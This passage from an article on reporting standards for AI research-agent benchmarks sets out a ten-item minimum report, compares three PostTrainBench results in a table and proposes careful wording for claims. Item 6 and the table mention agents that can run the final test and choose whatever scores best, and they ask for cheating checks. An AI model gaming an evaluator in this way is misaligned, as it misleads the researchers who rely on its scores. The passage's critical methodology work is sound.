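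The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic advises being sceptical of leads under 3 points until the set-ups are documented and matched. Tests that involve training a model may be even more sensitive to memory, since it limits which models and methods an agent can use.

### A minimum report

None of these proposals covers everything a reader needs. A report on a research agent should contain at least the following:

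1. The model's exact version, its settings and the company hosting it. More reasoning doesn't always help. In 21 of 36 comparisons by Kapoor and colleagues, higher reasoning effort left accuracy the same or lowered it. They also found that some hosts change the model behind an unchanged name.
2. The scaffold's version, prompts and tools. Companies keep updating Claude Code and Codex, so a product name doesn't identify the software.
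3. What persists between steps, including private reasoning, summaries, notes and logs. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differ mainly because of this.
4. The budget set and the budget spent, in hours, tokens, money and hardware, with memory limits. An agent that stops after an hour hasn't had a ten-hour test, and two systems with the same time limit may use very different numbers of tokens.
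5. The number of attempts and the rule for choosing between them. Ten attempts with a perfect judge and ten with a random choice give very different success rates.
6. The agent's access to the evaluator during the run. An agent that can call the final test can choose whatever scores best on it. The report should also give the results of any check for cheating and explain how flagged runs count.
7. Expert knowledge in the prompts or starting code, and any help during the run. One sentence about what was possible greatly improved AlphaEvolve's results on Nikodym sets.
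8. The tasks used to tune the scaffold, and any tasks left out of the final test. Tuning on the test itself can raise the score without making the agent better at other work. Omissions matter because they can change the difficulty. For example, Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini.
9. The number of complete runs, with an interval for each score and for the difference between scores. Scoring one finished product three times measures only the noise in scoring, not how much the agent's work varies.
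10. Two baselines that use the same model and budget. A general agent shows how much the specialised scaffold adds. Simple sampling, which makes independent attempts and chooses between them by the same rule, shows how much of that gain could come from extra attempts alone.

In PostTrainBench, where one attempt takes hours, the sampling baseline could be an agent that makes five separate two-hour attempts and submits the best model. Comparing this baseline with the specialised system would be fair only if the five attempts together used about as many tokens as that system.

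### Three PostTrainBench results

The table applies this list to three results that appear side by side in *TrainExplorer*. It assumes that the two general agents ran under the protocol that Rank and colleagues published. "Unstated" means that neither paper gives the information, though it may be available elsewhere.

| Item | GLM-5.2 in Claude Code | GLM-5.2 in TrainExplorer | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex |
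|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 31.7% | 39.0% | 36.2% |
| Model settings and host | unstated | unstated | unstated |
| Scaffold version | unstated | built on Claude Code, version unstated | unstated |
| Tools | files, shell, web search | library and code tools; web access unstated | files, shell, web search |
| What persists | files and a conversation that the scaffold can shorten | linked records of scores, lessons, logs and training pipelines | files and a conversation that the scaffold can shorten |
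| Budget set | 10 hours, one H100 | 10 hours, one H100 | 10 hours, one H100 |
| Tokens and money spent | unstated | unstated | unstated |
| Attempts | unstated | unstated | unstated |
| Selection rule | agent's own choice | highest score during the search | agent's own choice |
| Evaluator access | can run the final test | can run the final test | can run the final test |
| Cheating verdicts | unstated | unstated | unstated |
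| Expert knowledge | no method supplied | library built from over 300 papers | no method supplied |
| Help during the run | none allowed | none allowed under the protocol it says it follows | none allowed |
| Tasks used for tuning | unstated | unstated | unstated |
| Complete runs per task | unstated, probably three | unstated | unstated, probably two |
| Interval | unstated | unstated | unstated |
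| General-agent baseline | is itself one | GLM-5.2 in Claude Code | is itself one |
| Sampling baseline | unstated | unstated | unstated |

The guesses about the number of runs are based on the AIME scores. With one base model, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.0%, or 1.5 of 30 problems, so the figure must be an average of an even number of results. With the same base model, GLM-5.2 in Claude Code scored 1.1%, or a third of a problem, which suggests an average of three results. Readers shouldn't have to infer the number of runs from the decimals.

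The 31.7% for plain Claude Code probably comes from the public PostTrainBench results, although the main table in *TrainExplorer* groups that run with the specialised systems.

The tuning row also matters because the papers in TrainExplorer's library cover seven subject areas, which correspond to the benchmark's seven tests. The system might therefore gain less on a post-training task outside those areas.

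The published scores allow a rough interval, because both scaffolds worked on the same four base models. If d is the average difference across n base models and s is the standard deviation of the differences, the 95% interval is

d ± t × s / √n

where t is 3.18 for four base models. TrainExplorer beat plain Claude Code by 4.7, 10.7, 5.8 and 8.2 points. The average is 7.3 and the interval runs from about 3 to 11.5, so the gain is unlikely to be chance alone. The interval can't account for unequal token use or missing cheating checks.

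The same calculation, however, gives TrainExplorer an average lead of 2.8 points over GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with an interval from about −3.6 to 9.2. The individual differences are 2.9, 8.4, −0.8 and 0.7 points. Most of the lead comes from one base model, Qwen3-4B, and the two systems could well be equally good.

These three results also cannot show which model is better at post-training, because GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol never ran in the same scaffold. Running GPT-5.6 Sol in both Claude Code and TrainExplorer would give a result for each model in each of those two scaffolds.

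### Wording for three kinds of claim

A claim about models needs a shared scaffold. Claude Opus 4.8 also ran in Claude Code, so it can be compared with GLM-5.2. The capital letters stand for details that the developers would have to supply:

> Claude Opus 4.8 scored 32.9% on PostTrainBench and GLM-5.2 scored 31.7%, both running in version V of Claude Code with ten hours on one H100 and no supplied method. Each model attempted every task N times, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from A to B. The order may differ with another scaffold or budget.

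A claim about systems can compare different models and scaffolds, but it shouldn't credit the difference to either:

> TrainExplorer, using GLM-5.2 and a library built from over 300 papers, scored 39.0% on PostTrainBench. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex scored 36.2%. Both systems had ten hours on one H100. They used T and U tokens respectively. TrainExplorer submitted the model that scored highest on the final test during its search. The systems differ in model, scaffold and supplied knowledge, so the result doesn't show which of these caused the difference in scores.

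A claim about the upper limit has to describe how hard people tried to raise the score:

> This team's highest PostTrainBench score with GLM-5.2 was 39.0%, with ten hours on one H100 per task. P engineers spent W weeks testing S scaffolds and tuned them on separate practice tasks. Their last M changes did not improve scores on those tasks. GLM-5.2 can therefore score at least 39.0% under these conditions, and it could score higher with a better scaffold or a larger budget.
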